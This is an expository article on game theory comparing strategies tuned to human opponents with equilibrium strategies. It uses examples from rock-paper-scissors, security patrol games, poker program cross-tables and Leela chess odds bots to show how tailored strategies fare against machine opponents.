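# Strategies tuned to human opponents and how they fare against machines

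## Best responses, equilibria and exploitability

A strategy tuned to the way people play, including their errors, habits and conventions, can earn more from them than a cautious one. Such a strategy assumes that the other player is a person, but the other player is now often a machine, such as a poker program or a language model that bargains for a customer. The reverse happens when a program that learned by playing with machines has to deal with a person. Game theory has terms for what a player gains and loses when the other player changes, and rock-paper-scissors can introduce most of them.

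Suppose a person plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. Someone who always plays paper beats this person in 40% of rounds and loses in 30%, for an average score of 0.10 a round. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors would average -0.10, so paper is the best choice. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, however, always playing paper loses every round. A player who chooses randomly each round, giving each move an equal chance, averages 0 against any opponent.

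Always playing paper loses as much in one round against scissors as it gains in ten rounds against the person. If opponents arrive at random and more than one in eleven of them always plays scissors, the strategy loses money overall. An opponent that starts with a different move can do the same damage if it notices the constant paper and switches to scissors.

The 40/30/30 player is a simplification, but real players also have habits. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) had 360 students at Zhejiang University play 300 rounds each, in groups of six with random re-pairing. The students chose rock 36% of the time, paper 33% and scissors 32%. At the stakes above, always playing paper against those frequencies would earn only about 0.04 a round. But the students' moves also depended on the previous round. Winners tended to repeat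 their move, and in four of the five payoff schemes losers tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their last opponent. A player who knew this could predict the next move better than from the overall frequencies alone.

### The basic terms

A strategy gives a probability for each available action in every situation a player can face. An opponent model is a prediction of how another player will act in each situation, learned from data or assumed. "Rock 40%, paper 30%, scissors 30%" is a simple opponent model. A richer one would use the students' habits after a win or a loss.

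A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opposing strategy. Always playing paper is the best response to the 40/30/30 player. A counter-strategy is any strategy designed to profit from a particular opponent's tendencies, and the best response is the extreme case.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each move with probability one third.

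Rock-paper-scissors is also a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's loss. In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives a player the same average payoff, called the value of the game. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0.

The value provides a baseline for measuring how vulnerable a strategy is. Write u1(s1, s2) for player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses strategy s1 and player 2 uses s2, and write v1 for the value of the game to player 1. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, define the exploitability of s1 as

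ex(s1) = max over s2 of (v1 − u1(s1, s2)).

A strategy's exploitability is how much less than the equilibrium value it earns against the opponent that is worst for it. Calculating this requires finding that opponent, which is easy in rock-paper-scissors and very hard in large games. The values for the strategies discussed so far, plus one compromise, are below.

| Strategy | Average payoff against the 40/30/30 player | Average payoff against always scissors | Exploitability |
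|---|---|---|---|
| Always paper | +0.10 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | +0.07 | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| Each move one-third of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The 40/30/30 player's own strategy | 0 | +0.10 | 0.10 |

Always playing paper is ten times as exploitable as the flawed play it profits from. Best responses typically go to an extreme for a small gain, because the calculation ignores how they would do against other opponents. The compromise in the second row keeps two-thirds of the profit and cuts the worst-case loss to a third. Such compromises are harder to find in large games. Johanson and colleagues call their method for computing them the restricted Nash response.

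### Why an equilibrium strategy is safe

An equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game has an exploitability of zero. Let s1 and s2 be an equilibrium in which player 1 earns the value v1. By definition, player 2 cannot earn more by switching from s2. Since player 2's gain is player 1's loss, no such switch can hurt player 1. By playing s1, player 1 therefore earns at least v1 against every opponent, whether a beginner or a program built specifically to win.

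The guarantee applies to average results, so a safe player can still have a long run of bad luck. It also depends on the game being zero-sum. If both players can lose together, a change that doesn't help player 2 may still hurt player 1.

If a two-player zero-sum game has many equilibria, it does no harm for the players to have learned different ones, because the equilibria are interchangeable. If (s1, s2) and (t1, t2) are both equilibria, then so are (s1, t2) and (t1, s2). Playing s1 guarantees player 1 at least v1, the game's value to player 1, against any opponent, and t2 holds player 1 to at most v1. When s1 meets t2, player 1 therefore earns exactly v1, and neither player can improve by switching. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, named the interchangeability condition and noted that two-player zero-sum games always satisfy it. It can fail in general-sum games, in which the players'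 interests partly or wholly coincide.

Two poker programs from different laboratories can thus each compute an equilibrium without a shared convention or any earlier play against each other, and a mismatch between their equilibria will not cause either one to lose on average.

### Units of measurement in poker

Much of the evidence on tailored play comes from heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em poker. Each player receives two private cards, five shared cards follow in stages, and the players bet between stages. Before the deal, one player must put a big blind into the pot and the other a small blind of half that size. The players swap blinds after every hand. In the limit version, the rules fix the size of each bet. The no-limit version lets a player bet any amount up to all their chips.

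Researchers report results in thousandths of a bet per hand. A milli-big-blind is one thousandth of a big blind, and researchers abbreviate milli-big-blinds per hand as mbb/h or mbb/g, where "g" stands for game, meaning a single hand. Older work on limit poker uses the millibet, one thousandth of the small bet, which is the fixed bet of the first two rounds. In limit hold'em the small bet normally equals the big blind, so the two units are normally the same size. Poker players usually count big blinds won per 100 hands (bb/100), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/h.

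A player who folds every hand at the first opportunity loses one big blind in one hand and half a big blind in the next, an average of 750 thousandths of a big blind (milli-big-blinds) per hand, or 75 bb/100. Lisý and Bowling (2016) give this figure in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* for heads-up play under the rules of the Annual Computer Poker Competition, a contest between programs. A strategy with an exploitability above 750 would do better in the worst case by folding every hand. Professionals consider 50 milli-big-blinds per hand a sizable margin, according to *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Johanson and colleagues note that a player who is better by 10 millibets per hand would need over a million hands to be 95% certain of finishing ahead.

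Lisý and Bowling also work out a simple best response in poker, against an opponent who always calls, whatever the cards. The best response is to wait until all the shared cards are on the table and then bet everything if the chance of winning is above one half. The player bets on half of the hands and wins three-quarters of those bets, so with 200 big blinds at stake the profit is about 50 big blinds per hand. The player has no reason to bluff or hide the strength of a hand, because the opponent calls regardless. The same strategy would lose heavily against an opponent who folded everything except very strong hands.

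### What safety costs

An equilibrium strategy does not use an opponent model, so it wins less than it could against weak players. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, uniform play earns 0 from the 40/30/30 player and would also earn 0 from someone who played rock every time.

Poker suits an equilibrium player better, since some actions, such as folding a pair of aces before the shared cards appear, are mistakes against any sensible strategy. An equilibrium player profits from such mistakes without looking for them. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* with Cepheus, a program whose strategy is within 1 milli-big-blind per hand of an equilibrium. They put it on a public website and sorted 821 regular visitors into five tiers by skill. Cepheus won 225 milli-big-blinds per hand from the weakest tier and 87 from the strongest. The visitors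 were volunteers rather than a field of professionals, but the result shows that a program with no model of people can still beat them comfortably.

A near-equilibrium program wins less than it could from players with large and steady faults. Johanson and colleagues measured this gap between programs in limit hold'em. One such program won 93 millibets per hand from A60, a weak program left over from a failed experiment. A counter-strategy computed from records of A60's play won 2,170, so the near-equilibrium program won about 4% as much.

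*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) gives one reason for the gap, which is that programs that approximate an equilibrium ignore what earlier hands revealed about the opponent. A human professional who played hundreds of hands against the same person would use that information.

"Best" can therefore mean two things, and real programs do not always fall into a single ranking. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, reports that BluffBot beat Monash BPP by 527 millibets per hand, Monash BPP beat Teddy by 1,168, and Teddy beat BluffBot by 190. These three programs formed a cycle, but Hyperborean, which was based on approximating an equilibrium, beat all of them. It nevertheless won less per hand from either BluffBot or Teddy than BluffBot won from Monash BPP.

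### Self-play and a change of counterpart

Self-play is training in which an agent learns by playing against or with copies of itself. The simplest version, in which the agent always learns a best response to its latest copy, fails in rock-paper-scissors because the agent cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors. Bowling and colleagues describe counterfactual regret minimisation, which avoids this problem. Two learning algorithms play each other repeatedly. Each records its regret for every action, meaning how much more it would have earned by choosing that action in the past, and shifts its play toward actions with high regret. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies over the whole run approaches an equilibrium. A faster variant produced Cepheus after 1,579 passes through the game, which took 68.5 days of computing. The calculation needed the rules of poker but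 no records of human play.

An agent learns from playing particular opponents, whether they are people or copies of itself. Changing the opponent causes what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it meets in use, even though the rules, cards and payoffs stay the same. Murgoci and colleagues formalize this for poker by noting that once the opponent's strategy is fixed, the game becomes a decision problem for one player, with probabilities specific to that opponent. A new opponent brings the player into situations that were rare in training and changes what familiar situations mean. For example, a large bet that usually signals a bluff from one player may signal a strong hand from another.

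People and machines differ enough to affect how well a counter-strategy works, even in a very simple game. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 411 people with four language models from 2025 at rock-paper-scissors. They played 300-round games against simple programs with exploitable patterns, and the strongest language models won more often than the people. The researchers also searched for short programs that predicted each group's moves. The best program for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept a more detailed model of its opponent than the best program for people. A counter-strategy that relies on people being slow to notice a pattern has less time to work against such a player.

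When a strategy tuned to people meets a machine, the machine may not make the errors that the strategy exploits. The strategy may then only fail to profit, or it may lose heavily. In a two-player zero-sum game, its exploitability limits how much it can lose. A strong record against people is weak evidence about that limit, because they may never have found the most damaging line of play.

How well an agent that learned by playing machines does with people depends on the kind of game. If self-play has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, it is guaranteed an expected payoff only slightly below the game's value against any opponent, human or machine. In a cooperative game, the agent needs its partner to understand what it is doing, and a person who has never seen the conventions it developed with copies of itself may not be able to follow them.

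## Strategies built from models of human error

A strategy tuned to people in general needs a prediction of what people do. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) separates modeling the opponent from finding a good strategy against that model. When the opponents are people, researchers collect human decisions, fit a model to them and compute a response to it. They have used this procedure for poker counter-strategies and for agents trained on human bidding, among other things. Milec and colleagues warn that a best response can perform poorly when the opponent differs from the model. How much it can lose depends on the game and on the kind of error the model predicts.

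### Quantal response

People tend to choose better options more often than worse ones, but they don't always choose the best. Quantal response is a model of choice with this property. It gives the probability that a player chooses option i as

q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j),

where U_i is the average payoff from option i and the sum runs over all the options. The number λ measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At λ = 0 the player chooses at random, and as λ grows the player comes closer to always taking the best option. The size of λ depends on the units of payoff, so a value fitted to a game played for cents doesn't carry over to one played for dollars.

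Suppose a defender has one guard for two sites. A successful attack gains the attacker 10 at site A or 6 at site B, and the defender loses the same amount. An attacker who meets the guard gets nothing. Until now the guard has spent half the time at each site, so attacking A is worth 5 on average and attacking B 3. An attacker who maximizes average gain would always choose A. If 55 of the last 100 attackers chose A, the value of λ that makes those choices most likely is 0.1. If 75 had chosen A, the fitted value would be about 0.55.

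If the guard is at A with probability x, attacking A is worth 10(1 − x) and attacking B is worth 6x. The two are equal at the equilibrium, x = 0.625, where no attacker can average more than 3.75. However, an attacker with λ = 0.1 still attacks A fairly often when B is the better choice. The defender loses more from a successful attack on A, so the best schedule against such attackers has the guard at A more often, about 78% of the time, which lowers the expected loss to 3.59. An attacker who calculates will respond to this schedule by always attacking B, for an average gain of 4.70.

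| Attackers the defender expects | Time the guard spends at A | Average loss to those attackers | Average loss to an attacker who calculates |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (random choice) | 100% | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| λ = 0.1 | 78.3% | 3.59 | 4.70 |
| λ = 0.55 | 65.4% | 3.72 | 3.92 |
| Always choose the best option | 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |

The more error the defender expects, the further the schedule moves from the equilibrium and the more the defender can lose. In both middle rows the possible extra loss is about six times the saving, so tuning reduces the average loss only if fewer than about one attacker in seven calculates. Tuning can also do worse than the equilibrium against human attackers. A defender who prepares for λ = 0.1 but meets people with λ = 0.55 loses 4.19 on average.

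### Security games with human attackers

Security agencies have used models of this kind. An and Tambe (2012) describe PROTECT, a program based on quantal response that has randomised US Coast Guard patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. In *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy Against Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2011) tested the approach on human participants and found it did better than the leading earlier method. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) give the full design and more results in an extended study, *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*.

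In an online game modelled on the eight terminals of Los Angeles International Airport, each participant chose one of eight gates to attack, knowing that guards stood at three of them. The screen showed the probability of a guard at each gate and what the participant would win or lose there. The payoffs were not zero-sum, so a gate valuable to the attacker might matter little to the defender.

To fit the model, the researchers had 80 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, play 35 versions of the game. The best fit was λ = 0.55, while data from an earlier experiment gave 0.76. For each value, the researchers then searched for the guard probabilities that would earn the defender the most against attackers with that λ. The main test combined seven sets of payoffs with ten guard schedules, and at least 80 new participants played each of the 70 resulting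 games. Participants earned or lost one cent per point and learned their results only at the end.

The schedules tuned to quantal response did significantly better than DOBSS, which assumes a perfectly rational attacker, in six of the seven sets of payoffs. They beat maximin, which protects the defender against the most damaging choice of gate, in all seven. They beat COBRA, the leading earlier method for human attackers, in five.

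The payoffs, schedules and choices that Yang and colleagues published also show how three of the schedules would do against other kinds of attacker. The figures below are the defender's average points per game for the first set of payoffs.

| Guard schedule | Against the participants | Against an attacker maximising their own payoff | Against an attacker trying to hurt the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
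| DOBSS | −1.6 | between −4.0 and +2.7 | −4.0 |
| Tuned to quantal response (λ = 0.55) | +0.1 | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Maximin | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

DOBSS did badly because it assumed that an attacker who was indifferent between gates would pick the one that suited the defender. Its schedule made all eight gates about equally attractive to the attacker, but 36% of the participants attacked gate 8, which had a guard only 7% of the time and where the defender lost an average of 4 points per attack. A program that maximised its own payoff might choose gate 8 as well. A schedule that assumes perfect rationality is therefore also tuned to one kind of opponent, and it isn't necessarily safe against machines.

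The schedule tuned to people would have done slightly better against an attacker who calculated than it did against the participants, because such an attacker would choose gate 4, where the defender loses only 1 point if an attack succeeds. It would also have done better against a calculating attacker with the second set of payoffs (3.0 against 1.4) and the third (0.4 against 0.1). In the two-site example, by contrast, a calculating attacker was bad for the defender because the attacker's gains were the defender's losses. When interests only partly conflict, an opponent that makes fewer mistakes may do less damage. Against an attacker that wanted to hurt the defender, the defender would still have lost far more with the tuned schedule than with maximin.

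### Doing without a model of people

In *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, Pita, John and colleagues (2012) proposed MATCH, a method that assumes the attacker will take the option with the highest expected payoff but limits the damage if the attacker chooses something else. It does this without predicting how people err. If the attacker loses one point by choosing differently, the defender may lose at most β points. The researchers set β = 1 throughout. At β = 0 the method gives the same worst-case protection as maximin, and at very large β it gives the standard solution for a rational attacker.

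A study compared MATCH with the quantal-response method on 104 sets of payoffs, using 8,823 games played by 363 people. In the four sets taken from the earlier work, MATCH did significantly better in two and not significantly differently in the other two. In the 100 new sets, MATCH did better in 42 and worse in 6, with no significant difference in 52.

The quantal model had predicted the participants' choices poorly, and a statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 new sets. The value of λ used there, 0.75, may have been wrong for these games, so Pita and colleagues fitted λ separately for 15 of them. The fitted values ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, which suggests that λ describes people's behaviour in a particular game more than a stable human trait. With the fitted values and 41 participants, MATCH was still better in 8 of the 15 games, and neither method was better in the other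 7. The researchers had picked the 15 from games in which MATCH had already done better, so the comparison may favour it somewhat.

Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, responded with a better model of people. They kept the quantal formula but replaced the average payoff U_i with a weighted sum of three numbers on the participant's screen:

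−9.85 × (probability of a guard) + 0.37 × (reward) + 0.15 × (penalty).

Penalties are negative numbers, so a larger penalty also makes a gate less attractive. Under these weights, raising the chance of a guard by ten percentage points puts people off about as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points. The formula adds probabilities to payoffs instead of multiplying them, which is not a sensible way to calculate an expected payoff. But it fitted human choices in 51% of the test games, compared with 8% for the ordinary quantal model. The researchers had estimated the weights from only 33 people playing 10 games.

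Against online workers, the defender strategy tuned to this model beat MATCH in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and lost in one. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test with 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit, the tuned strategy won in 6 sets and lost in 3. There were fewer experts than online workers, which makes statistically significant wins harder to get, but the tuned strategy also had the higher average in fewer sets, 11 against the experts compared with 16 against the online workers.

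The experts also made fewer errors, with a fitted λ of 0.91 in the ordinary quantal model, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. A model of typical people thus lost much of its advantage against more careful people, although it didn't become a disadvantage. Moving to a larger game, with 24 gates and 9 guards, had a similar effect. The old weights gave 8 wins and 3 losses against MATCH, while weights fitted to the larger game gave 11 wins and 1 loss.

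All the attackers in these experiments were people. The trend from online workers to experts suggests how the tuned strategy might fare against a program that calculates expected payoffs, but the experiments didn't test this.

### Rock-paper-scissors predictors

A program can also learn one person's habits during play. A simple rock-paper-scissors predictor records what the player did after each earlier situation, such as winning with rock. When the situation comes up again, the program predicts the player's most common next move and plays whatever beats it. This exploits the habits Wang, Xu and Zhou found in their students, who tended to repeat a move after winning.

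Suppose a person who has just won with rock plays rock again half the time and plays paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The predictor plays paper, which wins half of these rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 net wins a round. An opponent who knows the predictor's rule can win all of these rounds by playing scissors. The predictor may eventually detect the change, but an opponent that can simulate the program can compute when the predictor will switch.

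How the predictor fares against a machine depends on the machine. It breaks even on average against uniform random play. But a predictor that follows a fixed rule has a pattern that another program could exploit, as language models exploited simple programs in a 2026 experiment by Wang and colleagues.

### Contempt in chess engines

Chess has no hidden information or simultaneous moves, so a strong engine can normally look for the best move regardless of its opponent. Contempt is a setting that makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker. The engine then avoids draws and simple positions, because a weaker opponent is likely to make mistakes if the game stays complicated.

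One way to make a chess program avoid draws is to score a draw as worse than halfway between a win and a loss. For a program playing White, notune's *LeelaQueenOdds* recommends settings that count a draw as −0.4, where a win is +1 and a loss is −1. Suppose the program can force a draw, or play on with a 30% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 40% chance of losing. With an ordinary draw score of 0, playing on is worth −0.1, so the program takes the draw. With a draw score of −0.4, playing on is worth −0.22, which is better than the draw, so the program plays on.

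If the estimated chances are right, that decision loses 0.1 points on average. Against a person who often goes wrong in complicated positions, the true chances may be better than the estimate, and the decision may gain points. Using contempt thus means taking a small risk in the expectation of mistakes that an engine of equal strength may not make.

### Chess programs that give odds to people

Strong chess engines beat people so reliably that games on equal terms are no longer interesting, but a game can be close if the engine gives odds, meaning it starts without a piece. Ordinary engines aren't well suited to this because they choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply well. Against good replies, every move loses for a player missing a queen, so the engine has little basis for choosing the moves most likely to trouble a person.

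Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine whose neural network learned through self-play. Its developers first adapted it by adding contempt, and their *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023) announced a bot that starts without a knight. Contempt alone was not enough for larger handicaps. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), also from Leela Chess Zero, reports that play worsened quickly as the developers removed more material, especially bishops. The network sometimes seemed to evaluate positions as if the missing bishops were still on the board.

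The developers then trained networks specifically for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes a network trained on games between Leela without a knight and an engine that imitated strong human players. In an unofficial match at 15 minutes a side plus 10 seconds a move, the network beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman with 14 wins, 2 draws and 2 losses. Komodo Dragon, another engine, had scored 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

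The opponents in training have usually been trained by behavioural cloning to imitate recorded human moves. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs the LeelaOddsBots, writes in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025) that the developers use between 100,000 and 500,000 games per network. Kolby McGowan, who generated many of the training games, explains in Kaufman's discussion thread that the odds network and the human-like network never swap colours. The new network therefore learns to play at a handicap with one colour and to predict human replies with the other.

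A change to the search made the bots stronger. The longer a chess program like Leela searches possible moves and replies, the better the replies it predicts. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) describes a way to build a form of contempt into the search. After a set number of visits to a position where the opponent is to move, the program stops improving its prediction of the reply, so it can keep searching its own options while still assuming that the opponent may miss the best defence. For queen odds, notune recommends a limit of 40 visits within a search of 15,000 positions. notune puts the gain at about 200 Elo points, which corresponds to scoring about 76% against the weaker version.

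The bots benefit from several human habits. An article on the chess site Lichess notes that Leela avoids exchanging pieces even when this makes its position worse, because people often go wrong later. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a post about people's results against the bot, describes people copying its fast pace and playing worse than they do against other people. Players also relax in winning positions, and some fall for stalemate tricks.

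Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports results from games in which the bot played without its queen against titled players who played without their queenside knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive games. The bot scored over 86% in about 300 games at the fastest time limits, so Kaufman allowed players three minutes plus one second a move. They played more than 400 games under the new limit, and only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, finished ahead, by 20 to 14. Felix Xie came closest of the others, losing 25 to 32.

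The slower time limit reduced the bot's performance by more than 100 Elo points, although players had also gained experience by then. Kaufman expects its results to fall noticeably with each added minute. This fits the idea that the bot relies on human error, since people with more time make fewer mistakes. Xiong also credited practice against another of the bots, so people can learn to play against this style.

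There is less evidence on how these strategies fare against machines. The developers test new versions against software, but Kaufman says they mainly use networks that imitate people. Those tests show whether a change works against the expected kind of opponent, but not how it fares against one that doesn't make human mistakes.

The sources offer more opinions than match results on how the bots would fare against stronger opponents. Lichess says that an opponent of Leela's strength would probably punish one of its knight retreats. notune warns that the queen-odds network is unlikely to work properly in normal chess, because it evaluates the starting position without its queen as equal. The network also learned to play only as White and needs a special setting to play well as Black. The network's limitations are effects of distribution shift, not just of wrongly predicting the opponent's replies.

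A useful test would give the tuned network and an ordinary one the same handicap against an engine of human strength that doesn't make human-like errors. If the tuned network's advantage over the ordinary one disappeared, that would show how much of its success depends on playing people. A queen-odds match against a full-strength engine would reveal less, because a strong engine should win with an extra queen whatever style its opponent uses.

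### Simulated players with human attitudes to loss

Prospect theory models how people judge risky gains and losses. People compare outcomes with a reference point, such as what they usually earn, and give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. With commonly used parameter values, a gain of 10 counts as about 7.6 and a loss of 10 as about −17.1. People also give too much weight to small probabilities.

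*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates contests between people, modelled with prospect theory, and AI systems, modelled as maximising expected payoff. Some of the simulated people know all the payoffs from the start, while others learn from experience, as the simulated AI does. The agents play seven two-player, two-action games, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, for 50,000 rounds per run.

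Neither kind of preference had a clear overall advantage. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. The learning prospect-theory agent did better than the simulated AI when neither could base its choices on earlier rounds, but payoffs were close to even when both remembered the last two rounds. In battle of the sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, the learning prospect-theory agent never did better than a different kind of opponent. In chicken, where both players lose heavily if neither gives way, it did better than the simulated AI in some settings, but neither was clearly better overall.

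No people took part in the simulations, and prospect theory may not describe how people would play these games. When Yang and colleagues used it to predict choices in their security game, more than 70% of participants chose a gate other than the one predicted. The simulated AI was a basic learning program with no model of human preferences, so the simulations didn't test a strategy designed to exploit those preferences.

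In repeated matching pennies, some learning prospect-theory agents chose one side about 90% of the time against an opponent that split its choices evenly. This did not hurt their results against that opponent, but a strategy designed to exploit the habit might have done better than an even split, since a best response to the same habit would have won about 90% of the rounds.

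## What a tailored poker strategy earns against the wrong opponent

Researchers have rarely tested strategies tuned to people against other kinds of opponents, but they have run a similar test between poker programs. In 2007, Johanson and colleagues computed a counter-strategy to each of seven limit hold'em programs, then played every counter-strategy against all seven and against an eighth program that approximated an equilibrium. Each counter-strategy beat the program it was designed for, sometimes by a huge margin, but most lost to nearly all the other programs.

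### Frequentist best response

Computing a best response requires knowing what the opponent would do in every situation. A rival's program rarely comes with that information, and limit hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 states, which made an exact calculation impractical. Johanson and colleagues instead estimated each program's strategy from its play, using a method they call frequentist best response:

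1. Record the target program playing a very large number of hands, with both players' cards visible even when one of them folds.
2. Translate each decision into a simplified game. In each betting round, this game sorts the possible cards into five groups by strength and treats all the cards in a group alike, which leaves about 6 billion states.
3. Count the program's actions in each situation. If it folded 20 times, called 120 times and raised 60 times, the model folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%. In situations that never came up, the model always calls.
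4. Compute the best response to this model in the simplified game, and use it in the real one.

The quality of the model depends on whom the target plays while researchers record its hands. In *Robust Strategies and Counter-Strategies*, a master's thesis on the same work, Johanson (2007) found that recording a program against itself was of little use, even over many hands. The program sometimes folds, which ends the hand and the observations. It also never enters situations that it avoids but another player could force on it. For example, PsOpti4, one of the seven targets, plans for at most three bets in a round, although the rules allow four. It never faces a fourth bet when playing itself, so those recordings can't show that it miscounts the pot when an opponent makes one.

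The researchers recorded each target playing against a simple program that never folds and chooses between calling and raising at random. They typically used five million hands, although one million gave reasonable results. Beating weak programs took far fewer. Johanson beat the very weak A80 with a response based on 10,000 hands, but needed about 600,000 just to break even with the much stronger S2298. At 40 hands an hour, a person would need 25,000 hours to play a million, so this method can't model an individual human player in the same detail.

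### The cross-table

The seven targets came from the University of Alberta's poker group. PsOpti4 and PsOpti6 were early programs that approximated an equilibrium, and S1239, S1399 and S2298 were later ones. A60 and A80 were failed attempts to create exploitative strategies. The eighth opponent, CFR5, approximated an equilibrium of the same simplified game that the researchers used for their responses.

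The programs played each set of cards twice, swapping seats the second time, to reduce the effect of luck. Most results are accurate to within 2 millibets per hand, and those involving the PsOpti programs to within 20. The table shows some of the results, measured in millibets per hand won by the strategy on the left. The averages cover all eight opponents, including PsOpti6 and S2298.

| Strategy | PsOpti4 | A60 | A80 | S1239 | S1399 | CFR5 | Average |
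|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −227 | −231 | −106 | −85 | −210 | −129 |
| Response to A60 | −442 | 2,170 | −701 | −359 | −305 | −620 | −142 |
| Response to A80 | −312 | −557 | 1,048 | −251 | −231 | −331 | −148 |
| Response to S1239 | −20 | −89 | −42 | 106 | 91 | −87 | 3 |
| Response to S1399 | −43 | −48 | −77 | 75 | 118 | −109 | −11 |
| CFR5 | 36 | 93 | 41 | 70 | 68 | 0 | 56 |

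Each response faced seven opponents other than its target, and the responses lost 42 of these 49 pairings. The averages understate these losses because they include each response's win over its own target. Excluding the 2,170 millibets per hand it won from A60, the response to A60 lost an average of 472.

CFR5 had no model of any of the seven targets, but it lost to none of them and won an average of 56 millibets. It also beat all seven tailored responses, by 41 to 620 millibets. A tailored strategy can therefore lose heavily to an opponent that was not designed to exploit it.

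CFR5 won little from bad players, however, taking only 93 from A60. Whether tailoring is worth the risk depends on how bad the target is and how sure the player is of facing it. The response tailored to PsOpti4 earned 101 more than CFR5 against PsOpti4, but an average of 225 less against the other seven opponents. If those seven are equally likely, a player would have to be about 69% sure of facing PsOpti4 for the tailored response to be the better choice. For the response to A60, the figure is only about 20%, because the gain from tailoring is so much larger.

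### Weak opponents and near-twins

A60 is so weak that it can lose far more than a player who folds every hand. Yet all six responses designed for other programs lost to it, by 48 to 557 millibets. A strategy that beats a good player can lose to a very bad one whose faults it was not designed to exploit.

Similarity between opponents helped in some cases. The same algorithm produced S1239 and S1399 from the same simplified game, and they differ only in how long it ran. The response to S1399 still beat S1239 by 75 millibets, but the response tailored to S1239 won 106. Johanson and colleagues take this 30% drop as a sign that best responses are sensitive even to slight changes in the opponent.

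The drop looks larger when compared with CFR5, which won 70 from S1239 without any tailoring. The response tailored to S1239 won 36 more than that, while the response tailored to its near-twin, S1399, won only 5 more. The response to S1239 kept more of its advantage against S1399, winning 91, compared with 118 for the response tailored to S1399 and 68 for CFR5.

Responses tuned to one program did lose to other related programs. PsOpti6 is a weaker variant of PsOpti4, with faults that the researchers thought people would find less obvious. The response to PsOpti4 lost 163 millibets per hand to PsOpti6, and the response to PsOpti6 lost 79 to PsOpti4. The response to A60 did worst against A80, a program of the same type, losing 701 millibets per hand, almost as much as it would have lost by folding every time.

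### Why the responses lose

A best response defends only against what the modelled opponent does. Consider the last betting round of a hand, with 8 small bets in the pot. The opponent bets 2 more, and the player holds a hand that can beat only a bluff. Calling costs 2 and wins 10 if the opponent is bluffing. If a fraction b of the opponent's bets are bluffs, calling earns

10b − 2(1 − b) = 12b − 2

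small bets on average, while folding earns nothing more. Calling therefore pays only if more than one bet in six is a bluff.

If one in ten of the modelled opponent's bets is a bluff, calling loses an average of 0.8 small bets, so the best response always folds hands of this kind. Against an opponent who is bluffing half the time they bet, the same strategy still folds, although calling would earn an average of 4 small bets, five times what folding saved against the modelled opponent. An equilibrium player calls often enough to make constant bluffing unprofitable, but loses a little by calling opponents who seldom bluff.

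Small differences can matter because the calculation picks a single action for each situation, whichever earns the most against the model. In the example, the resulting strategy always folds if the bluffing rate is 16% and always calls if it is 17%. A slight error in the counts, or a slight change in how the opponent plays, can therefore make the strategy's choice the wrong one.

The calculation doesn't reward the response for playing well in situations that the modelled opponent never creates. If the model never raises at some point in the hand, the response's plan for facing a raise there has no effect on its calculated winnings, so folding the best possible hand scores as well as any other plan. Against an opponent who does raise, the response follows whichever plan the calculation happened to choose.

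Missing data causes a related problem. In situations the researchers never observed, the model defaults to calling with any cards, so the response never bluffs there. But the real program may fold its bad hands and raise with its good ones. Johanson tried other defaults, such as always raising, but they did worse. The choice of default mattered less as the number of observed hands grew.

This mechanism likely explains A60's wins. Johanson describes A60 and A80 as similar to best responses, since their purpose was to defeat particular opponents. They probably play in unusual ways, which puts other strategies in situations they weren't prepared for. The cross-table gives only total winnings, so it can't confirm this.

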